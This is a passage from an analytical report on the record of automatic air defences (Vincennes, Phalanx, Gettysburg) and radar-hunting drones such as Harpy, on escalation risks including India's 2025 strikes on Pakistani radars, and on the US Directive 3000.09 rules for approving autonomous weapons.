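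One of the statements in force on Vincennes labelled an unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if it was flying above 55,000 feet at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Few airliners could meet those conditions. A statement for low, slow objects would protect the ship from more kinds of missile, but near a busy airport it would also apply to civilian aircraft. The captain therefore makes part of the decision to attack when approving the conditions, perhaps days before a target appears.

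Under the standing orders on Vincennes, only the captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the fighting on the captain's behalf, had the authority to release weapons. Even the officer who coordinated air defence for the group of ships did not have it.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz and had entered Iranian waters when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft. Seven minutes later, the cruiser shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

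The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, draws its findings largely from the ship's own data tapes. These showed that the airliner climbed steadily from take-off to 13,500 feet, inside its air corridor, and sent only the IFF code the airport had assigned it. Several of the crew, however, believed they were tracking an Iranian F-14 fighter diving at the ship.

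The F-14 label came from an operator who briefly saw a military IFF code on a separate display. He had pointed his equipment at the airport, and its range setting did not follow the aircraft as it flew away, so the code may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screen in front of the captain, Will Rogers. One officer stood up and suggested that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

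In the last half-minute before Rogers decided to fire, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his own display showed it climbing. He repeated this whenever there was a gap on the circuit, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. The air-defence officer advising Rogers passed the report on without checking the display in front of him. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure of what is happening reject data that do not fit.

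Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 nautical miles (37 kilometres), but he waited because the aircraft was not emitting the radar signals he expected from an attacker. He turned the firing key when the aircraft was about half that distance away, and no automatic rule fired the missiles. In the two minutes before he turned the key, one operator had pressed the guidance-beam request button more than 20 times because a colleague had not completed the authorisation.

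The two senior commanders who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading for the ship, had not answered repeated warnings and was low enough to attack even at 13,000 feet. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

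Events aboard the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, give Crist's view some support. Its crew saw the aircraft climbing, some of them identified it as an airliner, and its captain judged that it was no threat. But his decision was easier, because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not in a gunfight. Correct altitude reports would have given Rogers a reason to doubt the F-14 label, though he might still have fired.

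A written order had also biased the crew. Regional directives required ships to treat all aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", and Vincennes gave the airliner that label before anyone mentioned an F-14. Crist had the directive corrected. If the crew had built an automatic firing rule on the same assumption, Aegis could have attacked the airliner even if no one had made a mistake that day.

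Crowe noted that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Fogarty had pointed out that the large screen could not show altitude in real time, and Crowe suggested that the Navy look into marking aircraft on it as ascending or descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. Nobody faced discipline, and a memorandum in the Department of Defense's file directed that the one administrative censure "should be withdrawn".

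Crowe mainly blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle. His first public account had repeated the crew's errors. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that he had said the aircraft was diving and outside its normal corridor.

### Three accidents with Phalanx

The public accounts of the first two Phalanx accidents are much shorter. In October 1989 the American ship El Paso fired its Phalanx at a target drone during an exercise. The gun hit the drone, then fired at it again as it fell towards the sea. Some of the rounds struck the bridge of another American ship, Iwo Jima, killing an officer and injuring a petty officer.

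In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack off Kuwait, the battleship Missouri launched chaff to confuse the missile's radar. The Phalanx on the frigate Jarrett, operating in automatic mode, locked on to the chaff and fired. Four rounds hit Missouri, which was two to three miles away.

The gun's criteria covered the approaching object but not what lay behind it. In both cases, rounds that missed or passed through the target carried on towards a friendly ship. A crew can forbid fire in the direction of a neighbour, but ships manoeuvre, so somebody must keep updating the forbidden sector. That sector is also a gap in the ship's defence.

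The 1996 accident was more clearly a human mistake. During an exercise west of Hawaii on 4 June, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6E that was towing a target past the ship. According to TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, the gun fired at 3,000 rounds a minute in clear weather. Both airmen ejected, and a boat from the destroyer rescued them within minutes.

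The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reported that a Japanese navy official at first suggested a mechanical problem, and that the two navies stopped live firing by ships until the inquiry ended. The inquiry instead blamed the gunnery officer and the captain, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). Later accounts say the officer gave the order to fire too early, while the aircraft was still within the gun's range.

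*ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, an unofficial record on the Aviation Safety Network, lists the A-6E's speed as 340 knots and the target's distance behind it as 5.5 to 6 kilometres. At that speed, the target was 31 to 34 seconds behind the aircraft, so the ship's crew had to wait only about half a minute for it. The usual argument for letting the gun fire quickly did not apply, because this was an exercise and no missile was coming.

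### Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's two crew members ejected just before the missile reached it. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

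The crew of Vincennes misread accurate data, but on Gettysburg much of the data was missing or wrong. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* summarises the Navy's investigation in detail. The ship's IFF equipment had failed repeatedly, and so had Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions. The crew had also reduced the main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it shortly before they fired.

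The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new shift had taken over while the jets were returning and did not know about the IFF fault. Some of the crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed. Houthi forces in Yemen had fired drones and missiles at the ships that night, and the crew mistook the first jet for another anti-ship missile.

The captain, Justin Hodges, decided to fire. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators called the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that the crew had relied too much on the ship's technology. But they also wrote that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the shot. Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier's group but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group.

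In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, written before the Navy released its report, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, put more of the blame on software. He explains that the system automatically sends an IFF query before a missile launch and blocks the launch if it receives a valid coded reply. By his account, a known type of software fault held up some of these replies, and nobody had told the crew about it. An operator had also recognised the jet from its radar emissions, but he reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and that message was held up too.

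Eyer's account is unofficial, but a Navy officer later told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships across the fleet. The safeguard works only when a reply arrives. If the aircraft's equipment, the ship's receiver or the software fails, the system treats a friendly jet like a missile and allows the launch.

The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and started 15 training initiatives. Hodges lost his command in January 2025. The public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the error to poor joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not challenge the mistake strongly enough. It does not mention the faulty equipment. A captain should check before firing, but the amount spent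 on repairs suggests that the equipment was a large part of the problem.

### What a person could have stopped

American policy exempts defences like these from some of its checks on autonomous weapons, partly because a crew can supervise them. Supervision is a safeguard that HARM and Harpy lack, but it has limits. Phalanx fires 50 rounds a second, so if an operator takes two seconds to switch it off, it will still fire 100 rounds. Aegis crews can order "break engage" to stop an attack that has begun. Both cruisers fired missiles that home in on the ship's radar beam reflected off the target, so the ship can in principle stop guiding them.

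These powers help only if somebody notices the error in time to use them. During the Gettysburg shootdown, an airman said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute. The battle watch captain, who was monitoring the fight for the carrier group, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. On Vincennes, the missiles took 21 seconds to reach the airliner, and the crew believed throughout that they were defending themselves.

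| Incident | Who or what chose to fire | What failed | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | The captain | People, with poor displays and a biased standing order | Checking the altitude on a console |
| El Paso, 1989 | Phalanx, re-engaging a falling drone | Settings and supervision | A clear field of fire, or stopping after the first hit |
| Jarrett, 1991 | Phalanx in automatic mode | Target criteria and settings | Human approval of the target, at the cost of delay |
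| Yugiri, 1996 | The gunnery officer, by later accounts | People | Waiting about half a minute |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | The captain | IFF, software and people | Working IFF, or a check against other evidence |

A rule that a person must approve each shot would not have prevented the errors on Vincennes, Yugiri or Gettysburg, because a person approved the shots in all three cases. It would probably have helped on Jarrett, where an operator might have recognised the chaff, and perhaps on El Paso. But these five known accidents are a biased sample for judging the rule, because they leave out the occasions when somebody looked again and held fire, as may have happened with the third F/A-18.

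In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that, besides the power to approve or abort, operators need to understand how the system selects targets and where it goes wrong, to know what is happening around them, and to be able to question the system's output. Gettysburg's crew fell short on all of these, since they did not know that their IFF was faulty or that friendly jets were still in the air. The Vincennes crew, by contrast, would have done better to trust the machine's altitude reading over a colleague's spoken report. The Army trained operators to distrust the computer after the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, but such training would not have corrected the Vincennes error. The crew needed to check the spoken report against the console, which the advising officer could have done by glancing at his own screen.

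## Escalation: the Harpy sale to China and the strikes on Pakistani radars in 2025

In the earlier cases, Patriot and warship crews attacked friendly forces or civilians by mistake. A radar-hunting weapon can also worsen a crisis by hitting its intended target, if the country that loses the radar expects a larger attack to follow. The dispute over Israel's sale of Harpy to China and India's attacks on Pakistani radars in May 2025 help distinguish the danger created by a weapon's autonomy from the danger created by the choice of target.

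### A hundred Harpys for China

China bought Harpy in 1994. According to Shichor (2005), in *The U.S. Factor in Israel’s Military Relations with China*, Israel had reportedly sold China about 100 of the drones by 1999 for $55–70 million, or $550,000 to $700,000 each. Shichor writes that the sale upset American officials but that they did not explicitly object. DefenceTalk reported that the United States had approved the sale.

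In July 2002 the Washington Times reported that several Harpys had appeared in a Chinese military exercise in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan. In January 2003 Israel suspended negotiations on new arms exports to China at the request of the United States. That same year it agreed to renew China's stock of Harpy parts, and told the US government about the agreement. Components probably reached Israel in August 2004. By December American officials believed that Israel was upgrading the drones as well as servicing them.

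Accounts of the upgrade differ. Shichor thought it might include sensors for finding radars that had been switched off, which would have required something like Harop's camera. Flight International, citing American sources, described a datalink that would let forces on the ground assign specific targets to drones already in the air. DefenceTalk reported that the new parts would let the drones attack air-defence radars, but Harpy had been able to do that from the start.

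American officials feared that the upgrade would help China attack American and Taiwanese command facilities and forces in a future war, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Reach China Arms Deal*. Shichor adds that they saw the upgrade as a threat to the Seventh Fleet, the US Navy's force in the western Pacific. They demanded that Israel stop the work and confiscate the components, which belonged to China.

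Harpy had no American-made subsystems, as FlightGlobal noted, so Washington could not block the work by withholding parts. To put pressure on Israel, it suspended cooperation on several other projects, including the F-35 fighter, and the Pentagon threatened to exclude Israel from the F-35 altogether, according to the Middle East Forum's *At What Cost Israel-China Ties*. In July 2005 the Israeli defence minister, Shaul Mofaz, cancelled a trip to the United States after American officials demanded a written apology.

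Israel and the United States announced a settlement on 16 August 2005. Israel agreed to end the Harpy deal, compensate China and consult the United States about sensitive exports, but the United States did not get a veto over them. Israel returned the drones to China without the upgrade. The United States had therefore stopped the upgrade but had not achieved the real aim of confiscation, which was to take the Harpys away from China.

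American officials were worried about who owned the drones and whose radars they would probably attack, not about their autonomy. For about ten years Washington had tolerated a Chinese drone that searched an area and attacked without human approval. If Flight International's sources were right, the version it opposed would have given Chinese operators more control over each attack, because they could have chosen the radar. Autonomy did add to the drone's military value, since China could use it against mobile batteries without knowing where they were.

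### Copies on both sides of the Taiwan Strait

Shichor predicted that China would soon develop its own version of Harpy, if it had not already. In July 2017 China paraded the ASN-301, a truck-launched drone that closely resembles Harpy. Taiwan, which had reportedly bought a newer Harpy model from Israel, developed a similar radar-hunting drone called Chien Hsiang. The 2005 agreement restrained one supplier, Israel, but by then China had owned about 100 Harpy drones for years and could study them.

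China and Taiwan can now each send drones to wait for the other's radars to turn on. In a crisis, a side that kept its radars off to protect them would lose warning of an attack. Neither has used drones this way against the other, and the closest case so far is the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan.

### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed groups based in Pakistan, and shortly after midnight on 7 May it struck nine sites there that it linked to militants. It did not attack Pakistani air defences. Ladwig (2026), in *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor*, interprets this as a deliberate sign of restraint, though he accepts that no public document proves it. An Indian defence attaché later said that India had lost aircraft because of political limits on its targets, but senior commanders denied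 political interference.

Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian aircraft that night. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) found evidence for up to four. India said that Pakistan sent drones and missiles against military targets in 15 places the following night, which Pakistan denied.

India attacked Pakistani radars on the morning of 8 May. The Press Information Bureau's *Pakistan’s Bid to Escalate Negated* (2025), India's official account, describes strikes on "Air Defence Radars and systems at a number of locations" and calls them a response "in the same domain with same intensity". It adds that India had "reliably learnt" that an air-defence system at Lahore was out of action. The next day an Indian officer said armed drones had gone to four more air-defence sites and destroyed one radar, according to the Embassy of India, Rabat's *Transcript of Special briefing on OPERATION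 SINDOOR (May 09, 2025)* (2025).

Neither account named the weapon, and SSPC (2025) noted soon afterwards that official sources had not confirmed which systems India used. The best evidence is wreckage recovered in several parts of Pakistan, which the Stimson Center reports is consistent with the Harpy, the Harop and the Banshee, a British-made target drone that India probably used as a decoy. The Diplomat's *The First India-Pakistan Drone War* (2025) lists the Israeli Harpy and Harop among six kinds of drone that India sent in three waves.

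Decoys are useful alongside weapons that wait for a radar signal before attacking. An expert told the BBC in *The first drone war opens a new chapter in India-Pakistan conflict* that a drone flying into defended airspace can prompt a crew to switch on its radar, which a loitering munition or radar-hunting missile can then attack. Ladwig believes Pakistan's drones were similarly meant to make Indian radars transmit, so that Pakistan could map them.

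A Pakistani military spokesman identified the drones as Harops, according to The Wire. He first said Pakistan had stopped 12 of them, and later raised the number to 29. Pakistan claimed to have stopped another 48 by midday on 9 May, for a total of 77. It also acknowledged that one attack had injured four soldiers and caused "partial damage" to equipment, and reported one civilian death.

The largest claim concerns two early-warning radars, at Chunian and Pasrur. A study by the CHPM, a Swiss military history centre, concluded that Harops and Harpys had put both out of action between 7 and 9 May, according to The Wire's *Pakistan Had Tactical Victory on First Night of Op Sindoor*. But Indian officers listed Chunian and Pasrur among the sites India struck on the night of 9–10 May, when it was also using cruise missiles, so it is uncertain which weapon hit the radars.

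| Claim | Made by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An air-defence system at Lahore was out of action on 8 May | India | Pakistan admitted partial damage to equipment in one attack, which supports part of the claim |
| A drone destroyed a radar on the night of 8–9 May | India | Less documentation than for the first attack |
| Strikes disabled radars at Chunian and Pasrur | India and the CHPM | The Stimson Center knew of no commercial images confirming it in May 2025; Ladwig says later imagery suggests damage |
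| Pakistan shot down 77 drones by 9 May | Pakistan | Debris confirms losses but not the number |
| Pakistan sent no drones on the night of 7–8 May | Pakistan | Videos and witnesses show Indian defences firing, which makes the denial hard to believe |

Several later accounts rest on Adrien Fontanellaz's CHPM study. Ladwig cites it often, and Fontanellaz repeats his conclusions in Naik and Fontanellaz (2026, in *When Strategy Met Geopolitics*). The agreement among these accounts therefore adds little independent confirmation.

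By 9 May India had claimed two successes. If Pakistan really shot down 77 drones, India lost about 38 for each success. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis* concludes from such figures that the drones did badly, and predicts that both countries will turn to long-range radar-hunting missiles. But the 77 may include decoys, and the calculation leaves out radars that crews switched off for fear of attack. The Stimson Center thinks these shutdowns may have helped India's larger strikes on 10 May.

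### Who chose the radars

Indian commanders chose the type of target and at least some of the locations. They referred to four air-defence sites, which suggests that planners sent the drones against known positions. Nobody has published the search areas, the signal lists or the time limits.

Human control over each attack depended on the type of drone. Harpy needs no operator, while Harop normally has one, though Dawn reported that Harop can also work fully autonomously. No one can tell from the wreckage which mode a Harop was in.

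If the debris included Harpys, these strikes are the best public evidence so far that anyone has used one in combat, but they don't show that the drone found its target by itself.

### How the strikes looked from Pakistan

India presented its attack of 8 May as a response to Pakistan's drones. Pakistan denied sending any, so its public saw the attack as unprovoked, and its military spokesman said India had "lost the plot". Even Pakistanis who believed the Indian account could see the attack as an escalation, because the targets were in Lahore and Karachi, the country's two largest cities, while Pakistan's drones had mostly gone to smaller places. An analyst quoted by Dawn thought India's choice of targets showed an intent to escalate.

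Pakistan also had a military reason for alarm, because each radar India destroyed left it less able to stop a later air attack. Analysts disagree about whether India intended this. Ladwig argues that India suppressed only enough radars to limit its own risk and was not preparing to take control of the air. Naik and Fontanellaz write that the Indian Air Force used loitering munitions to wear down Pakistan's defences before it struck the air bases. Pakistani commanders could hardly have told these two purposes apart at the time, since either would have involved the same initial attacks.

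In the early hours of 10 May, India struck at least 11 sites, including Nur Khan air base near the capital. A Pakistani officer who saw the loss of radars as a warning of a larger attack would have been right. Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles the same night, and the order of events is disputed. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire that afternoon.

The radar strikes probably added to the pressure on Pakistan to retaliate, but they were not its only source. India had already hit Pakistani territory on 7 May, and artillery fire was killing people in Kashmir. On the evening of 9 May Pakistan's spokesman said that India "should take a hit" for the damage it had done. An Indian air marshal later said the strikes of 10 May were a response to "relentless" Pakistani drone attacks. Neither man gave the radars as the main reason.

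India would have sent much the same message by attacking the same radars with piloted aircraft or cruise missiles. Autonomy made the attack easier to order, because India could search for radars without risking crews, but Pakistan objected to where and when India attacked. There is no sign that anyone in Pakistan thought a drone had chosen its own target, or would have reacted differently if one had.

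### Radars that also warn of nuclear attack

The danger would be greater if a radar also served a country's nuclear forces. Researchers call this mixing of nuclear and conventional systems "entanglement". Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, describes three ways a conventional attack on such a system could lead to nuclear war (Acton 2018).

The oldest is crisis instability, in which a country that fears losing its ability to retaliate has a reason to use its nuclear weapons first. Acton calls the second "misinterpreted warning". The attacker destroys a radar for conventional reasons, but the victim concludes that the attacker is blinding it before a nuclear strike. In the third, the "damage-limitation window", the victim does not expect an immediate nuclear attack but fears that without its warning systems it could no longer limit the damage if nuclear war came later, for example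 by shooting down missiles. It therefore feels pressure to act while it still can.

These arguments also apply to crewed aircraft, since a pilot with a bomb can destroy a warning radar as easily as a drone can. But a seeker that matches signals cannot identify what a radar's information is used for, so only the people who prepare the target list and the search area can exclude warning radars. They may not know which ones to exclude, because countries seldom publish how their nuclear warning systems work.

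The largest early-warning radars are harder to home on than ordinary air-surveillance radars, which reduces the risk. They generally use long wavelengths, and a small antenna measures the direction of long waves poorly. A receiving antenna's beam width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For an antenna 20 centimetres wide and a wavelength of 3 centimetres, this gives 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees. At a wavelength of 70 centimetres the ratio is 3.5, so the antenna gives almost no direction at all. Designers can improve on this by comparing signals from several antennas, but a drone the size of Harpy has limited room for them.

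Ukraine's attacks on Russian early-warning radars in 2024 are the clearest test of Acton's argument. On 23 May a drone damaged a radar site near Armavir in southern Russia, and three days later another targeted a site near Orsk, well over 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Both sites belong to the network that would warn Russia of a nuclear missile attack. An American official told the Washington Post that the strikes worried the United States because Russia might think its nuclear deterrent was under attack. The official also said the sites had not supported the war in Ukraine, but a Ukrainian official replied that the radars tracked Ukrainian drones and missiles.

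Russia's published policy at the time listed attacks that could disrupt its nuclear response among the possible grounds for using nuclear weapons, but Russia did not use them. That is mildly reassuring, though this case carried less risk of escalation than the ones Acton worries about. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia could have mistaken the strike for the start of a nuclear attack only if it believed the United States was behind it. Russia also still had other warning radars.

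The radars were large buildings at fixed, well-known positions, and public reports do not suggest that the drones homed on the radars' signals. People in Ukraine chose the sites. The danger came entirely from the choice of target, and a rule against autonomous weapons would not have prevented the attacks.

India and Pakistan are closer to Acton's case because both have nuclear weapons. No public source shows that the radars at Chunian and Pasrur served Pakistan's nuclear forces specifically. But India can deliver nuclear weapons by aircraft, so a radar that watches for Indian aircraft gives some warning of a nuclear attack as well as a conventional one.

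The later strikes on more sensitive targets did not involve radar homing. According to the CHPM, as summarised in Theatrum Belli's *Guerre indo-pakistanaise*, India's strikes on 10 May hit underground complexes at Murid and near Sargodha. The complex near Sargodha is reputed to hold nuclear warheads. Ladwig found no evidence that India was aiming at the warheads, and the Indian Air Force denied hitting a suspected nuclear site in the area. Nur Khan air base was also a sensitive target, because it is little more than a kilometre from the offices that plan Pakistan's nuclear forces.

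The United States grew alarmed before those strikes. On 9 May, after new intelligence, Vice President Vance called the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn of a high probability of "dramatic escalation". The Stimson Center suggests that American officials may have seen Pakistan preparing missiles or changing the readiness of its nuclear weapons, but nobody has published what they saw. Two rounds of radar strikes came before the call, but the timing alone does not show that they caused the alarm.

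Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) recommend that governments first make their own officials and officers aware of entanglement, a step they can take without an opponent's agreement. For a radar-hunting weapon, the practical step would be to keep known warning radars off its target list and outside its search area.

### Wars at machine speed

Michael Horowitz made a different argument in his 2019 article *When Speed Kills*. If weapons can fight faster than people can decide, a government may fear losing a war before it can respond, which gives it a reason to strike first or to hand more decisions to machines. Neither side can inspect the other's software to see how many decisions it has handed over, so each may assume the worst.

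In 2020 the American research institute RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which describes a wargame about a future crisis in the western Pacific. Players commanded both piloted and autonomous forces, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve, although an opponent may have no way to see such a change. Such a wargame can show how escalation might happen, but not how likely it is.

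Neither Harpy episode fits this pattern. The dispute over China lasted for months and involved no fighting. In May 2025 the seeker may have reacted to a radar within seconds, but the crisis developed from night to night, and governments and senior officers decided on each round. Indian commanders described an "escalation control mechanism" that coordinated the three services, and the CHPM found that political leaders had set the aims and left the military to manage escalation. Drones also fly slowly, and Harpy takes more than half an hour to cover 100 kilometres at its top speed of 185 kilometres an hour.

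Horowitz's argument applies better to automatic defences such as Patriot and Aegis, which may have to fire within seconds. The public record does not show that Pakistan switched its remaining batteries to automatic in response to losing a radar, but if it had, the radar-hunting weapons and the automatic defences could have made each other more dangerous.

### When the order comes to stop

A government that wants to end a crisis needs its forces to stop attacking, but a Harpy without the optional radio link could go on searching for hours.

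This could have mattered during the ceasefire of 10 May. According to the Indian foreign secretary, a Pakistani general telephoned his Indian counterpart at 3.35 p.m. Indian time, and they agreed to stop all firing at 5 p.m., 85 minutes later. A Harpy that can fly for nine hours would still have been in the air at 5 p.m. if its crew had launched it after 8 a.m. and it had found no signal. Even the older version, which can fly for 2.7 hours, would still have been in the air if it had been launched after about 2.20 p.m.

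A ceasefire might also prompt air-defence crews to switch on radars they had kept off to avoid attack, and a Harpy still overhead would dive at the first one that matched its programmed targets. Pakistan would see an attack after the ceasefire had begun and could not tell whether India had broken its word or lost control of a drone.

There is no evidence that this happened. India may have had no Harpys in the air by then, or may have set short missions. A commander can also prevent the problem by launching fewer drones as talks begin, or by programming an early end to the search. This is the one argument that depends mostly on autonomy, because a Harop operator could call off the attack on hearing the news, provided the radio link held.

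### Losing a drone instead of a pilot

Unmanned weapons may also make a crisis easier to contain. In 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment. He said killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If the aircraft had carried a crew, he would have been under far more pressure to strike.

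An analyst told The New Arab that India turned to Harops in May 2025 to avoid losing more aircraft or having pilots captured. This is plausible given the losses of 7 May, and especially given 2019, when Pakistan captured an Indian pilot and the two countries came close to a wider conflict. Pakistan said it had destroyed dozens of drones, and India showed no sign of wanting to retaliate for them.

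But a drone protects only the attacker's crew. By Pakistan's account, the strikes of 8 May injured four soldiers and killed a civilian, and losses like these make its government want to respond. Cheap, expendable weapons also make it easier to attack in the first place. India sent no piloted aircraft into Pakistani airspace during the four days, but its drones reached Karachi, Lahore and Rawalpindi. Ladwig describes drones as a "prominent escalatory channel" in the conflict, because they make it harder to tell reconnaissance, harassment and attack apart.

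The RAND study concluded that piloted forces may deter an opponent better than unmanned ones, since a government that risks its own people shows that it is serious. If leaders send drones because losing them matters little, the opponent may dismiss the warning, and the next one may have to be larger. India's radar strikes on 8 and 9 May did not persuade Pakistan to stop, and within two days India was firing cruise missiles at Pakistani air bases.

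## How the United States authorises weapons that select targets

Officials decide whether their forces may have the weapons described so far years before commanders decide when to fire them. In the United States, the main rules for that decision are in Directive 3000.09, a Defense Department policy. The department issued the first version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), in November 2012 and replaced it with a longer text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in January 2023. Because the directive is not a law, the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

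Another update to the directive seems to be overdue. The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 set a deadline of 3 September and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public one. The directive had never had a fixed schedule for revision before the memorandum, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

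### What needs senior approval

The directive covers weapons that can select targets automatically, whether or not they use artificial intelligence. A defence official quoted in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) expected that some autonomous weapons would never use it. The directive excludes mines, cyber weapons, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand, for example through a wire.

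An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from this review.

| Exempt weapons | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | An operator selects each target or specific group of targets, and the weapon has no mode meant to work autonomously | A missile fired at one located radar |
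| Defences of bases with people in them and of crewed ships and vehicles | An operator supervises, the targets are equipment, and the attack is very fast or very large | Patriot, Phalanx, Aegis |
| Defences of uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations | An operator supervises, and the targets are equipment | A gun protecting an uncrewed ship |
| Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force | The targets are equipment | A microwave device that disables a drone's electronics |

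The directive's word for equipment is "materiel", which in Pentagon usage includes ships, tanks and aircraft. A defence limited to materiel targets may therefore still kill the people inside them.

Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and trained crews. Officials must also record why a weapon is exempt, once before development and again before it enters service. But no senior official outside the normal buying process has to agree.

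The exemption for supervised defences is hard to justify given their record, since it covers the kind of weapon that shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003. The crew's lack of time during an attack justifies an automatic mode, but it is a poor reason to skip a review that would take place years earlier. The better argument for the exemption is that armies had decades of experience with these defences by 2012, and that a supervisor can stop them after a first mistake. The directive defines supervision as the ability to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but a single mistaken Patriot shot in 2003 was enough to kill two men.

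### Questions, signatures and waivers

The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, sign twice, before development and again before the weapon enters service. The third signer is the under secretary responsible for research the first time, and the under secretary responsible for buying and maintaining weapons the second time. A working group of lawyers, testers, engineers and military planners advises them.

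The reviewers have to verify a list of points at each stage.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before entry into service |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations with the real controls, training and tactics confirm this |
| Time and area | The weapon finishes its attack within the limits they intend, or else stops or asks an operator | No separate item |
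| People and objects that are not targets | The design and the planned use account for the risks to them | No separate item |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and somebody monitors for new causes of failure |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed the weapon, and engineers can reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behaviour |
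| Operators | No separate item | They have adequate training, understandable controls, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Weapons that use artificial intelligence must also meet the department's ethical principles for AI. One of these, "governable", requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

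The second list omits the limits on time and area, but the directive still requires them for all weapons it covers, including the exempt ones. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will stay within them.

Formal development begins only after engineers have completed and reviewed a preliminary design, so the armed forces can research an autonomous weapon and build early prototypes without the three signatures. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as entry into service.

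If there is an "urgent military need", any of the officials who sign can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgency, set an expiry date for the waiver or require anyone to announce it. The waiver covers only the senior review and its checklist. The duties to test the weapon, train its operators and review its legality also appear elsewhere in the directive, so on a plain reading they still apply.

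### Two HARMs and a Harpy

A HARM fired at a located radar counts as semi-autonomous if tactics maximise the probability that the seeker will detect only that radar, but the directive sets no minimum for that probability. If many similar radars are nearby, the probability can be low even when the crew has done everything possible to raise it.

A simple model shows how much the crew affects the risk of the seeker finding the wrong radar. Suppose other radars of a listed type are scattered at random, averaging one per 500 square kilometres, and the seeker searches a circle of radius r kilometres around the target's expected position. The probability that the circle contains no other matching radar is e^(−πr²/500). This is over 99 per cent for a radius of 1 kilometre, about 85 per cent for 5 kilometres and 8 per cent for 20. Real radars are not scattered at random, and many are switched off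 at any given moment. But the same missile could produce all three results, depending on how well the crew knows the target's position and where the seeker begins to look.

Crews can also fire a HARM to search for a radar that is not transmitting yet, as NATO crews often did over Yugoslavia. How the directive classifies this shot depends on what the planners know. If they have tracked one battery to a particular wood and expect its radar to come on, an operator has selected an individual target, and the missile is still semi-autonomous. If they know only that batteries of a certain model are somewhere in the valley, they have selected a type of target, which is not a "specific target group". The missile would then be working as an autonomous weapon, and none of the exemptions applies. Commanders may not use a weapon in this way without specific approval.

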